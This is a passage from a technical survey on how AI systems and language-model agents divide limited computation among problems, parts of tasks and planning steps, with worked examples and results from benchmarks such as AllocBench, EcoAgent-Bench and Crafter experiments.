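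A version of the small model specialized for mathematics was better than the trained model at solving the problems but worse at dividing the budget among them. With 1,024 tokens and the easiest problem first, it averaged 1.42, compared with 1.15 for the trained model. With the AIME problem first, it used too much of the budget on that problem and its average fell to 0.79, while the trained model scored 1.12.

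The most informative experiment tests which parts of the training matter by removing them. In the versions without cost tags, both training stages select only for correct answers.

| Training | Medium, 1,024 tokens | Medium, 512 tokens | Hard, 1,024 tokens | Hard, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, with cost tags | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Both stages, correctness only | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
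| Reinforcement learning only, correctness only | 1.18 | 0.72 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| First stage only, with cost tags | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| First stage only, correctness only | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

With 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, the model did slightly better without cost tags. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone raised its score on hard exams from 0.49 to 1.15. The model did not have to estimate cost or benefit in that version, so a learned budgeting rule was enough, as measured by reward, at the training budget. This fits the design of the exams. Each contains exactly one problem of each kind, and the model rarely solves the AIME problem, so most of the strategy is to recognize that problem and spend few tokens on it.

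With 512 tokens, the version with cost tags did better by 0.17 points on medium exams and 0.25 on hard ones. This looks like the insufficiency under change described earlier, where a rule that works during training fails when the budget changes. But the 512-token budget was both smaller than the training budget and new to the model, and either could explain the result. Predicting costs may help whenever tokens are scarce, even if the model has practised with 512, or it may help a model adapt to any new budget, including a larger one.

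The researchers tested larger budgets, of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but not on the version trained for correctness alone. The version with tags scored about 1.14 at both, almost the same as with 1,024 tokens. Either the model could not have solved any more problems or it had not learned to use the extra tokens. Training both versions with 512 tokens and testing them with 1,024, and vice versa, would separate the effect of a tight budget from the effect of an unfamiliar one.

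Shorter answers may also account for part of the difference. A reward for correctness under a limit of 1,024 tokens gives the model no reason to use fewer, so it may learn solutions that fit that limit but not a smaller one. The table offers some support for this: when the limit was halved, the version that went through only the first stage, without tags, lost less than 0.1 points, while the versions trained with reinforcement learning for correctness, either after that stage or alone, lost between 0.4 and 0.64. But the first-stage version does not predict how many tokens it will need either, so its small loss shows that a model can cope with an unfamiliar limit without forecasting, although it started from a lower score.

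The tags also fall short of an estimate of the value of computation. They predict how long a solution will be but not how likely it is to be right, except when the model marks a problem to be skipped. In a further comparison, a separate program used the first-stage model's tags in an explicit calculation, sorting the problems by predicted length and keeping the shortest ones that fitted the budget. This changed the scores by 0.02 or less at every setting, whereas reinforcement learning added between 0.12 and 0.17. However, the program only selected among finished answers and could not make the model write shorter ones.

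### Tests of newer models

Several later studies tested stronger models, but not on the same exams. Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol a budget of reusable choices instead of tokens. In the simplest version, the model sees 60 balls in eight colours, one at a time. It may keep up to three colours, and each one it keeps earns a point for the current ball and for every later ball of that colour. Three colours are common and five are rare, but the model isn't told which. A good strategy is to wait until a colour has appeared at least twice before keeping it.

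All four models mostly did this, choosing a colour at first sight in only 4 to 28 per cent of cases. Wang and Xu then replaced the colours with types of numerical problem, and keeping a type meant writing a script that could solve later problems of that type. The types appeared in the same order as the colours had, but the models now used their budget at first sight in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

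In one intermediate version, the items were numerical problems but the model only had to choose "keep" or "pass", and first-sight choices stayed between 0 and 33 per cent. In another, keeping a type also required writing some code, even if the code did not work, and the rate rose to between 85 and 99 per cent for three of the models and to 39 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models could save a limited budget for better uses, but largely stopped doing so when they had to write code.

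How many points a model loses by choosing at first sight depends on the information it has. Wang and Xu made sure that at least one of the first three items in each sequence was of a rare type. In these sequences, waiting for a second appearance earns 43.0 points on average and choosing at first sight earns 34.6. If every mixture of types were equally likely, the two strategies would earn 37.0 and 36.7, so a model that chose at first sight would lose almost nothing. The sharp change in each model's behaviour is better evidence than its score, because the best strategy had not changed. The two GPT models also ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have made them choose earlier.

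Wang and Xu suspect that training is responsible. Developers commonly train models to code on long series of unrelated problems with separate rewards, so a script written for one problem never helps with the next, and the model gains nothing by saving anything for later. They did not test this explanation. They did train an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the game with coloured balls, and its first-sight choices fell from 74 to 6 per cent. The improvement carried over to versions with coins or arrows but disappeared when the items were mathematics problems, even though the model still only had to keep or pass.

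A separate budget for each task is simpler, but models can ignore that too. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, gave models research questions and tools that each used a stated amount of the budget, such as 18 units for a keyword search and 260 for a deep-research tool. On 115 questions that needed the deep-research tool, GPT-5.4 never used it. The researchers then varied the budget so that the lowest level was too small for the tool and the higher levels were large enough. GPT-5.4's use of it rose only from 0 to 3 per cent. A system that compared the tool's benefit with the available budget should have changed its behaviour once the budget was large enough, and so should a simple rule that used the budget as a cue.

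Agents also tend to continue for too long. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict, at each step of a task, how much more of the budget they would need, and to warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they would probably fail. Task performance was only weakly correlated with prediction accuracy (about 0.35). Training improved the predictions.

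### Simple rules and cheap forecasts

An equal split did better than the models' own decisions in the long exams and the binding plans, and waiting for a problem type to repeat would have been enough in the script-writing task. Current models' poor allocation is therefore not evidence that good allocation needs explicit reasoning about the value of computation. It does suggest that training on one problem at a time does not teach a model to weigh problems against each other. This is unsurprising, since tokens saved on one problem cannot be spent on another in such training. Even a model trained to vary the length of its reasoning with each question, as in the methods for separate problems, would lack practice at giving up one answer to get another.

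Ranking questions by points per token would be a natural next step beyond an equal split. It requires predicting how many tokens each question will take, and models seem to be poor at predicting this in words. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that every model tested as a coding agent had difficulty predicting its own token use before starting a task.

The information may be easier to extract from a network's internal activity. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) used a small language model's activations as it read a question to predict whether a model would succeed and how much its answer would cost. On eight of nine sets of problems, the cost forecasts reduced spending at the same accuracy. They were most useful for reasoning models, whose answers vary widely in length.

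Suppose such a predictor gives the model an 80 per cent chance of solving a 10-point question in 4,000 tokens, and a 90 per cent chance of solving a 6-point question in 1,000. The first question offers 2 expected points per thousand tokens and the second offers 5.4, so the model should start with the second. This calculation is a light form of explicit reasoning because it uses a run-time estimate of what computation would gain, but it takes only one pass through a small network and a division for each question. Without the chance of success, it would be a plain budgeting rule, which would rank these questions the same way, at 2.5 and 6 points per thousand tokens. The two versions would differ most on exams with many questions that the model cannot solve, where a model using the plain rule would keep spending tokens on short, high-scoring questions it had little chance of solving.

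## Tasks whose parts depend on one another

An exam gives points for each question, but other tasks give no credit for individual parts. A program with one broken module may not run, and a proof with one false step does not establish its conclusion. Tasks made of parts are difficult for a budgeting rule because familiar parts can combine in more ways than training could cover, and because work on one part can change the value of work on another.

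### Combinations of familiar parts

Suppose every task is a sequence of five parts, each belonging to one of 20 types. There are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible tasks, too many for a system to learn and store a separate budget for each. But 20 performance profiles, one for each type, would cover them all if the system also had a rule for combining profiles. If the quality of the whole is the sum of the qualities of the parts, the system can divide its computation as it would among separate problems that share a budget. With 100 units to divide, a recursion over the parts and the remaining budget takes fewer than 30,000 simple steps.

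This counts as explicit reasoning about the value of computation if the system combines the profiles when a new task arrives, but not if a designer combines them beforehand and stores the result. A network might also learn to map the list of types directly to a good division of the budget. When qualities add up and returns diminish, the other parts affect a part's share only through the shadow price, so the network would not need training on most of the 3.2 million tasks.

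### When each part needs the other

Adding up the qualities of a task's parts ignores how the parts interact. Suppose a task earns a reward of 1 if both of its parts succeed and nothing otherwise. Each part has a 0.1 chance of success. One unit of work on a part raises that chance to 0.9 but deducts 0.2 from the reward. Without any work, the task succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. One unit raises this to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The gain of 0.08 is less than the deduction of 0.2, so a system that relies on one-step values stops immediately. A second unit, spent on the other part, would raise the probability to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Together, the two units would add 0.80 to the expected reward and deduct 0.40.

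The only difficulty is that a unit of work on one part gains 0.8 times the other part's chance of success. With three such parts, working on all of them gains 0.728 against a computation penalty of 0.60, which is still worthwhile. With four, the gain is 0.656 and the penalty is 0.80, so the system should skip the task. But if two of the four parts have already had their unit of work, finishing the other two is worthwhile, because it gains 0.648 against a penalty of 0.40. A rule that counts the finished and unfinished parts gets all these cases right, because the parts are identical.

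When the parts differ, taking logarithms can remove the interaction between them, because the chance that every part succeeds is the product of their separate chances, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Under a hard budget, a system can therefore treat the parts as separate problems, with the logarithm of each part's chance of success as its payoff. Suppose instead that each unit of computation subtracts λ from the reward, and let P be the whole task's chance of success under the plan. If returns diminish on the logarithmic scale, the best plan works on each part until one more unit would raise the logarithm of its chance by only λ/P. The other parts matter only through P, although the system must also check that the plan is better than doing nothing. Both shortcuts assume that the system learns nothing about which parts have succeeded until the end.

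The value of one piece of evidence can depend on another in the same way. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) considers a system that earns 1 for a correct label, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for leaving an item unlabelled, so labelling is worthwhile only if the system is more than 75 per cent sure. Suppose two labels are equally likely, and each observation independently points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. One observation alone is worth nothing, because it leaves the system only 70 per cent sure. Two observations agree 58 per cent of the time, and when they do, the system is about 84 per cent sure, so the pair is worth 0.22 on average. A system that chose observations one at a time by their immediate gain would never make the first one.

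### A known option that reverses the order

Parts can also interact by competing. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a system will eventually choose one of three options. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option 3 has a known value. The system can find out the exact value of option 1 or option 2, and each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff.

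Suppose option 3 is worth 0. A system that stops immediately takes option 2, which averages 1. If it examines option 1 first, half the time that option turns out to be worth 1.5 and the system takes it. Otherwise it takes option 2, so the overall average is 1.25. The gain is 0.25, or 0.05 after subtracting the 0.2 penalty for examining an option. Examining option 2 has no immediate gain, because even its low value of 0.25 is better than the alternatives, which average 0.

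If option 3 is instead worth 1, the one-step value of examining option 1 is still 0.05. But a low result for option 2 would now lead the system to take option 3, so examining option 2 gives an average of 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.375. The gain is 0.375, which leaves a one-step value of 0.175 after subtracting the 0.2 penalty for an examination. Option 2 is therefore now the better one to examine. The ranking by full value, which allows for a second examination, reverses in the same way.

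| Worth of option 3 | Computation | One-step value | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Examine option 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | Examine option 2 | −0.20 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | Examine option 1 | 0.05 | 0.1375 |
| 1 | Examine option 2 | 0.175 | 0.20 |

No index rule can reproduce this switch, because an index rule scores each option only by its own state, and the states of options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases. The formula for Pandora's problem gives option 1 an index of 1.10 and option 2 an index of 1.35, so a system that follows it always examines option 2 first. That is right when option 3 is worth 1, but it loses 0.0375 when option 3 is worth 0. The index is optimal in Pandora's problem because the searcher has to open a box before taking its prize, whereas here the system can take option 2 without examining it.

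A simple budgeting rule is still possible when index rules fail, because it can use the value of option 3 as an extra cue. The best policy examines option 1 first if option 3 is worth less than 0.4, examines option 2 first if option 3 is worth between 0.4 and 1.35, and stops immediately if option 3 is worth more than 1.35. Hay and colleagues also proved that, in any problem of this kind, the values of the known option at which computing is worthwhile form a single interval. Deciding whether to stop therefore requires at most two thresholds on that value in each state, though deciding which computation to run may be more complicated.

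For larger problems, they propose a "blinkered" policy. It considers any number of further computations on one option at a time and represents the other options by the highest average worth among them. A designer can calculate the necessary values beforehand for a range of possible alternatives. In simulations with 25 options, this policy did significantly better than the one-step policy and several other methods. Reducing the other options to a single number loses some accuracy. In the three-option example, the blinkered policy's values equal the one-step values, so it switches from option 1 to option 2 when option 3 is worth 0.75 instead of 0.4.

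### Schedules worked out in advance

Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein developed a more general way to combine parts, which *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) describes for robots. The parts are anytime algorithms, programs whose results improve the longer they run. A speech recognizer might use one to classify the speaker's accent, another to suggest what the speaker said, and a third to check which suggestion makes linguistic sense. Each has a conditional performance profile, which gives the expected quality of its output for every combination of running time and input quality. The profiles represent how the parts interact, because a poor result from one part lowers the expected quality of the next part's output for the same running time.

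A process called compilation uses these profiles to work out, for every total running time, how much of it each part should get. In Zilberstein's simplest example, a diagnosis step comes before a treatment step. After *t* seconds their qualities are 1 − e^(−at) and 1 − e^(−bt), and the overall quality is the sum of the two. With *t* seconds in total, the best time for diagnosis is

x = (ln a − ln b + bt) / (a + b),

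and treatment gets the rest. Suppose *a* is 4, *b* is 0.5 and the system has four seconds. Diagnosis should get 0.91 seconds and treatment 3.09, for a total quality of 1.76, compared with 1.63 for an equal split. If the total is less than about half a second, the formula gives diagnosis more time than there is, which means that diagnosis should get all of it. The designer works this out once, and the running system only has to apply the formula.

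Compilation is hard in general. Zilberstein reports that deciding whether any schedule reaches a given quality is NP-complete in the strong sense, so it stays hard even when the numbers are small. A faster method, local compilation, finds the best profile for a small group of parts, then treats that group as a single part and repeats the process one level up. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the program. The result is optimal if no part's output feeds into more than one other part, better input always leads to better output, and the number of inputs to each part has a fixed limit.

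The first condition is the most restrictive. Suppose a robot cleans up a camera image, then uses it both to find obstacles and to locate its goal. Extra time spent cleaning the image improves both later steps, so the system has to schedule all three steps together. For programs like this, Zilberstein describes approximate methods that run quickly but do not guarantee the best schedule.

*Observation Subset Selection as Local Compilation of Performance Profiles* (Radovilsky, 2012) relaxes the condition that better input leads to better output. This extends local compilation to choosing a set of measurements whose results are statistically related and whose values do not simply add up. The algorithms give approximate answers and require the relationships to form a tree.

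When a task meets the conditions for local compilation, its parts can be combined without explicit reasoning at run time, even if they interact. But a schedule fixed in advance is sure to be good enough only if the parts perform as expected. Zilberstein notes that such a schedule can be optimal in a completely predictable world, but that adjusting the time given to each part as results come in is much better in an uncertain one.

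### How language models respond to composed questions

Language models do not come with performance profiles, so researchers have studied how they divide computation by measuring the length of their reasoning. If two questions are unrelated and each token carries the same penalty, the right amount of thinking for each question is the same whether they come separately or together. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested whether models' reasoning on a pair of questions is as long as their reasoning on the two separately, added together. They joined 500 mathematics questions into 250 pairs, with the questions in each pair taken from different subjects, and gave ten reasoning models every question alone and every pair together.

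The mismatch score is the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens a model used on each pair and the total it used on the two questions separately, divided by the sum of those totals. A score of 0 would mean perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, so the length for a pair was typically off by a third to a half. Two models whose training controls the length of their reasoning scored 0.33 and 0.34, no better than several of the others. Nearly all the models did use more tokens on questions that required more steps, which is a cruder way of adjusting to difficulty.

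Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because each length is an average over only eight attempts and random differences can only raise the score. It is also not always best to use as many tokens on a pair of questions as on the two separately. If a pair earns credit only when both answers are right, as in the two-part example, tokens spent on one question are worth less when the other answer is likely to be wrong. A system penalized for each token might then reasonably think less about the pair. But this would not explain an example in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square it, and was less accurate when it only had to square.

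Zhang and colleagues then trained four models on correct solutions from a larger model, choosing the solutions whose lengths came closest to adding up. The smallest model's score fell from 0.53 to 0.31, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 52.4 per cent. Training it on randomly chosen correct solutions from the same source raised its accuracy only to 49.3 per cent. Across the four models, choosing by length raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more than choosing at random. The comparison does not rule out that the chosen solutions were better in some other way, such as containing less repetition. After training, the lengths of the models' solutions were still about as far from adding up as those of the best untrained models.

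A developer can also divide the tokens from outside the model. *Plan and Budget* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to split each problem into subquestions and rate their difficulty, then gives a larger model a token allowance for each. Its theory assumes that *b* tokens reduce the uncertainty about a subquestion to c/b^β, where *c* is the initial uncertainty and β describes how quickly it falls. The aim is to minimize the sum of the remaining uncertainties within a fixed budget. When β is the same for every subquestion, each one's best share of the tokens is proportional to c^(1/(β+1)). If β is 1 and one subquestion starts with four times the uncertainty of another, it should get twice as many tokens.

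This theory sums separate terms, so it cannot account for an early mistake that spoils everything after it. It also requires values of *c* and β that nobody can observe directly. In practice, the method sets each subquestion's share of tokens from its difficulty rating and position, usually giving more to earlier steps. The method is a budgeting rule because it does not estimate the benefit of additional tokens.

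The rule was still useful. On MATH-500, the researchers scored a 70-billion-parameter model by squaring its accuracy and dividing by the number of tokens it used. The model scored 4.55 with a single limit for the whole problem, 5.16 when it was also shown the subquestions, and 5.89 when each subquestion had its own limit. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from breaking up the problem, before the budget was divided.

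Giving more tokens to early steps seemed to help most on TravelPlanner, where the model must write an itinerary that satisfies many constraints. The 70-billion-parameter model met the constraints in 29.7 per cent of cases when token budgets depended only on difficulty. When the budgets also fell steeply from one step to the next, it met them in 32.7 per cent of cases and used slightly fewer tokens. This gain is consistent with early choices limiting later ones, but it is only about as large as the variation between runs, which is two to three points.

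Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTTS*, measured interaction between steps more directly. In their question-answering task, one step finds relevant passages and the next writes several answers and merges them. They varied the quality of the passages and recorded how many answers an 8-billion-parameter model needed to write to reach its highest accuracy. When the passages scored about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy peaked at 10 answers. At 0.60 it peaked at 20 answers, and at 0.35 it was still rising at 90. In this task, doing the first step well reduces the need for work on the second, which is the reverse of the two-part example.

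A budgeting rule could handle this by estimating passage quality and setting the number of answers accordingly. AgentTTS instead uses a language model to search for a good way to divide computation among the steps before deployment. The model proposes divisions, tests them and learns from the results. With three steps and two possible models for each, there can be up to a million divisions, and testing one often takes several hours. The search involves much reasoning about where computation helps, but the resulting system can follow a fixed allocation.

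### Replanning as parts succeed or fail

A fixed allocation wastes computation when the system can see which parts have already succeeded. Suppose a task has two parts, each attempt at a part succeeds half the time, and the budget covers four attempts. Reserving two attempts for each part gives the task a 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 chance of success. Repeating the first part until it succeeds and then moving to the second requires no estimates and raises the chance to 0.69, because attempts the first part does not need go to the second.

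The choice becomes harder when parts can run at the same time, attempts can use different models, and the task has both a budget and a deadline. *On Time, Within Budget* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks like this, in which some parts can start only after others have succeeded. A recursion over the finished parts, the money left and the time left gives the exact best policy, but calculating it quickly becomes impractical. If five parts are ready, and the system can choose among three models and four numbers of parallel attempts for each part, it has 12 options per part and 12⁵ = 248,832 possible actions. Each action can lead to 32 combinations of successes and failures.

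Their planner approximates this recursion while the task is running. It selects some of the possible actions and simulates the rest of the task many times for each, assuming that the system will then follow a simple rule such as "use this model and make four attempts at every part that is ready". It carries out the action with the highest simulated chance of finishing within both limits, observes which parts succeeded, and plans again. This is explicit reasoning about the value of computation, because the planner forecasts what each use of the remaining budget would achieve. The simulations continue to the end of the task, so they also account for the value of the first unit of work in the two-part example.

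On programming and proof tasks, the planner finished within budget and on time more often than the methods it was compared with, across a wide range of budgets and deadlines. Its simulations depend on estimates of how likely each model is to complete each part and how many tokens that will take. The researchers obtained these estimates from many earlier runs. If the estimates were exact, and the planner considered every action that the simple rules recommend, it would do at least as well as the best of those rules, apart from sampling error. A system facing unfamiliar parts would have to make the estimates itself, and errors in them could cancel the advantage of planning.

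## Long horizons and computation that pays off late

A plan, a map or a script can improve every later step of a task, so the computation that produces it may take a long time to prove worthwhile. Researchers say such tasks have a "long horizon", but they use the phrase for three different situations.

A long horizon sometimes means only that the system makes many decisions in a row. A robot might think briefly before each of 500 moves. If the thinking before a move affects only that move, and the penalty per unit of computation stays constant, the moves are like separate problems, and a rule that works for one works for all of them.

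The phrase can also mean that the reward arrives long after the computation. A chess program might spend a minute on its tenth move and win the game sixty moves later. The delay makes training harder because it is difficult to tell which of the program's many choices led to the win. But training that rewards the final result still counts late benefits, so it can produce a simple rule that allows for them, such as thinking longest in the opening.

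Finally, over a long horizon, the system may be able to reuse the result of a computation. The computation's value then depends on how often the system will use the result, which it may not know when deciding whether to run it.

### Spending ten to save one

Suppose a computation uses 10 units of compute and saves 1 unit on each later step. A one-step estimate, which counts only the next action, gives a net saving of 1 − 10 = −9, so the computation appears not to be worthwhile. With *n* steps left, the true net saving is *n* − 10, which is positive only if more than ten steps remain.

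If every training episode has 100 steps, a system that always runs the computation at the start gains 90 each time and doesn't need to estimate the computation's value. The same rule would work if every episode had a million steps. If lengths vary but the system can observe how many steps are left, it needs only a simple threshold rule, which is to run the computation when more than ten steps remain.

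The decision is harder when lengths vary and the system has to infer them. Suppose half the tasks have 4 steps and half have 40. Running the computation at the start loses 6 on the short tasks and gains 30 on the long ones, for an average of 12. A system that could recognize the long tasks from their descriptions and run the computation only on those would average 15. Any task still going after four steps is a long one with 36 steps left, so a system that waits until then to run the computation averages 13. Waiting is a budgeting rule, since it uses only a count of steps, and it gets most of the available gain.

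A simple rule can limit the loss even when nothing is known about how long tasks will last. The system works without the computation for ten steps and runs it only if the task continues. At worst it loses 10 on those steps and another 10 by running the computation, for a total of 20, compared with 10 if the length had been known in advance. Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, after a skier deciding when to stop renting skis and buy a pair.

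An estimate of the number of remaining steps becomes more useful when computations also vary in the resources they use and save. A computation that uses 30 units and saves 2 per step is worthwhile only if more than 15 steps remain, while one that uses 5 and saves 0.1 per step needs more than 50. A system can judge both with the same forecast, along with any other computation if it knows how much that computation uses and saves. Variation in the horizon therefore creates more need for explicit reasoning than a long horizon does.

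Later benefits do not always justify computing now. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) studies a gambler who pulls levers with unknown payout rates. The gambler can think ahead before each pull, but each unit of thought reduces the total reward by a fixed amount. The paper proves that the gambler does best by thinking only when this will change the next pull. Thinking that matters only later can wait, because most of the situations it would prepare for never arise. The computation that saves 1 per step passes this test because it improves the next step too, but working out step 50 before taking step 1 usually fails it.

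Putting off thinking is a mistake if it will take more computation later. In language-model agents it often will, because the model has to read a growing record of observations, failures and messages each time it plans. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how this makes replanning slower and its duration less predictable as a task goes on.

### Why one-step estimates stop too early

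An estimate that counts every later action is still short-sighted if it ignores later computations. Suppose the computation that takes 10 units consists of ten pieces that take 1 unit each, and the savings begin only when all ten are done. With 40 steps left, the whole computation saves 40 units, so its net value is 30. But the first piece saves nothing alone, so its one-step value is −1 and the system never starts. If nine pieces were already done, the one-step value of the tenth would be 39.

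A policy based on one-step estimates never computes when the best policy would stop, because the best policy could also run that one computation and then stop. Hay and colleagues proved that this one-step policy is right to stop if it would also stop in every state that further computation could reach. The ten-piece example does not meet this condition, because the one-step policy would continue after nine pieces.

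In one case that satisfies the condition, a system chooses between an option with a known chance of success *p* and an option whose chance could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Each computation simulates one trial of the uncertain option. After *n* trials, the one-step gain is at most

p(1 − p) / (n + 3),

whatever the results were. Once this falls to the cost *c*, it stays at or below *c*, because *n* only grows. The best policy therefore never runs more than p(1 − p)/c − 3 computations. If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.001, the limit is 247, and a table of about 31,000 entries would hold the whole policy.

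Their more general bound limits the average number of computations to the gain from perfect information divided by *c*. It holds because the best policy does at least as well as stopping immediately, but no better than a perfectly informed choice minus the cost of the policy's computations. The bound loosens as the horizon grows. If perfect information would save 1 per step and each computation costs 10, the best policy runs at most 10 computations on average in a 100-step task and at most 100 in a 1,000-step task. A longer task can therefore justify more computation, but the bound does not guarantee that any of it is worthwhile.

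### Looking beyond the next computation

Callaway and colleagues call their method of weighting estimated gains Bayesian metalevel policy search. It relies on the idea that a good series of computations should gain at least as much as its first computation would alone, and no more than perfect information would. Its full formula for the value of a computation *e* is

w₁ × (one-step gain) + w₂ × (gain from perfect information) + w₃ × (gain from perfect information about the matters *e* concerns) − w₄ × (cost of *e*).

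The third term is the gain from knowing for certain only the facts that *e* bears on. If *e* simulates a tornado hitting one city, the term is the gain from knowing that city's fate. The first three weights add up to 1, and w₄ is at least 1 because any further computations that *e* leads to also use resources. Callaway and colleagues chose the weights by Bayesian optimization, which tries some weights on practice problems and uses the scores to decide which to try next.

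In their tree-planning task, where a taller tree means more moves to plan, their method's lead over the one-step policy grew with the height of the tree and was largest when the penalty for computing was low. Across trees of two to six moves, their method averaged 0.392 per move, compared with 0.307 for the one-step policy and −1.740 for a policy that computed as much as possible. On trees of two and three moves, it achieved 98.4 per cent of the best policy's score.

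All the thinking in that task happens before the first move. A system that can also think between moves should prefer moves that leave it good choices to think about. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one holding two boxes of money and the other five. You choose a room and then pick one box. The rooms are equally good if you must pick blindly, but the room with five boxes is better if you can look inside them after entering. With amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100, the best of two boxes averages about $67 and the best of five about $83.

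Sezener and Dayan calculate two values for each action, one as if the system will learn nothing more and another as if it will learn everything before its later choices. The true value lies between them. They used these values to choose simulations in Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by simulating what might follow, and their method did better than several standard versions. The second, higher value can overrate a move that leads to many uncertain options, because it is calculated as if later computation were perfect and used no resources.

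### Planning while the world moves

In many real tasks the world changes while the system thinks. Lin gives the example of a drone that has to counteract gravity while it plans. In Lin's model, thinking is an action like any other, with a penalty and an effect on the system's position. Lin's result on how hard it is to find the best mix of thinking and acting assumes that the system knows in advance how its planner will progress. Without this knowledge, the system would have to learn the planner's behaviour by trial and error.

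Lin's practical method predicts the gain from one more round of planning by assuming that the upper bound on each action's cost will next drop by between zero and the size of its last drop. From this it estimates how likely another round is to change the chosen action, and how much that change would reduce the cost. If it has no record of earlier drops for its current position, it plans for one more round to get one.

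Lin tested the method in four windy grid worlds, each 100 by 100 squares. The table compares the cost of the system's initial plan with the cost of the best plan. The difference between them limits how much thinking could help.

| What happens during thinking | Initial cost divided by best cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays in place | 10.5 to 11.3 | Better than every simple rule, at all prices tested |
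| The system stays in place, but the starting square is very expensive | 8.6 | Large improvement |
| Wind usually pushes the system away from the goal | 3.8 | Little improvement |
| The same, with an extra row of wind that helps it return | 1.8 | Much better than without the extra row |

In the world where planning on the starting square carried a high penalty, Lin's method moved the agent to a square with a lower penalty before doing most of its planning. A rule that planned only at the start did very badly there. In the third world, though, planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was close to optimal, and it did better than Lin's method, which sometimes got stuck. The wind would blow the agent to an unfamiliar square, where the method had no record of its planner's progress and had to plan again, and the wind would blow the agent elsewhere in the meantime. However,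 a designer would have to know the world to pick the right number of rounds for the simple rule.

Predicting several rounds ahead should in principle correct the bias towards stopping early. When Lin tried it, prediction errors accumulated and performance was poor. So a full value based on bad forecasts can be worse than a one-step value that the system recalculates at every step.

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, replaced these predictions with learning. Their planner usually needs several rounds to produce its first plan, so a one-step method like Lin's would predict no improvement from one round and act immediately. They trained a network on many random problems to choose, up to 20 times per problem, between carrying out the current plan and planning for another round. It could also choose between quick, rough planning and slower, more accurate planning. Its inputs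 described the planner's progress, the problem and the penalty for another round, which varied from 0 to 10.

In a treasure-diving game, this network had the lowest average combined penalty for planning and acting on 1,000 new problems. When planning was penalized more heavily, it stopped sooner and planned more roughly. Removing the planning penalty and the problem description from its inputs hurt performance more than removing the measures of progress or the choice of planning style. In a race-car game, the measures of progress barely changed the average penalty, so the network could do well there without monitoring the planner closely.

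Budd and colleagues also tried giving the network an explicit estimate of how good the current plan was. An estimate that took little computation was inaccurate early on and led the network to stop too soon. An accurate one increased the computation needed for each round by about 50 to 100 per cent. This outweighed the benefit of knowing the plan's quality, and the network learned to stop almost immediately.

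The network that did best falls near the border between a rule and explicit reasoning. It learned to predict the total future cost of each choice, including the effects of later planning, so it avoids the one-step error. But it never estimates the gain from planning separately from the price, so it counts here as a budgeting rule. It adapts to different prices because it was trained on them, and it might choose badly at prices above 10.

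### How often a language-model agent should plan

A language-model agent works through a task by repeatedly reading an observation and writing an action. It can also write a plan before any action and follow it for many steps, so the result of planning is reusable. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent should write a new plan when the expected improvement in future reward, compared with keeping the old plan, outweighs the tokens, delay and instability that planning adds. Instability matters because an agent that keeps changing its plan may never finish one.

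They tested this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, using two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger one, which had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. The smaller model then improved through reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores, with the number of generated tokens in brackets.

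| Model and training | Never plans | Plans every 4 steps | Plans at every step | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | 0.343 (560) | 0.379 (11,511) | 0.349 (38,836) | not tested |
| 8B, imitation only | 0.286 (992) | not tested | not tested | 0.343 (1,870) |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 0.274 (505) | not tested | not tested | 0.210 (10,819) |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | 0.298 (878) | not tested | not tested | 0.387 (1,714) |

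For the large model, planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and led to a lower score. In a second game, where agents navigated a partly hidden graph, the one that always planned backtracked most often. Asking a model to plan "only when necessary" did not help, since it usually planned at every step or not at all.

The small model did best after learning to choose when to plan, but the experiment does not show that its timing was responsible, because Paglieri and colleagues did not train a small model to plan every fourth step. Such a model might have done as well. The researchers do report signs of sensible timing. Another language model judged the games and found that the trained agent replaced 41 per cent of its plans for good reason, such as the appearance of a monster, compared with 35 per cent before reinforcement learning.

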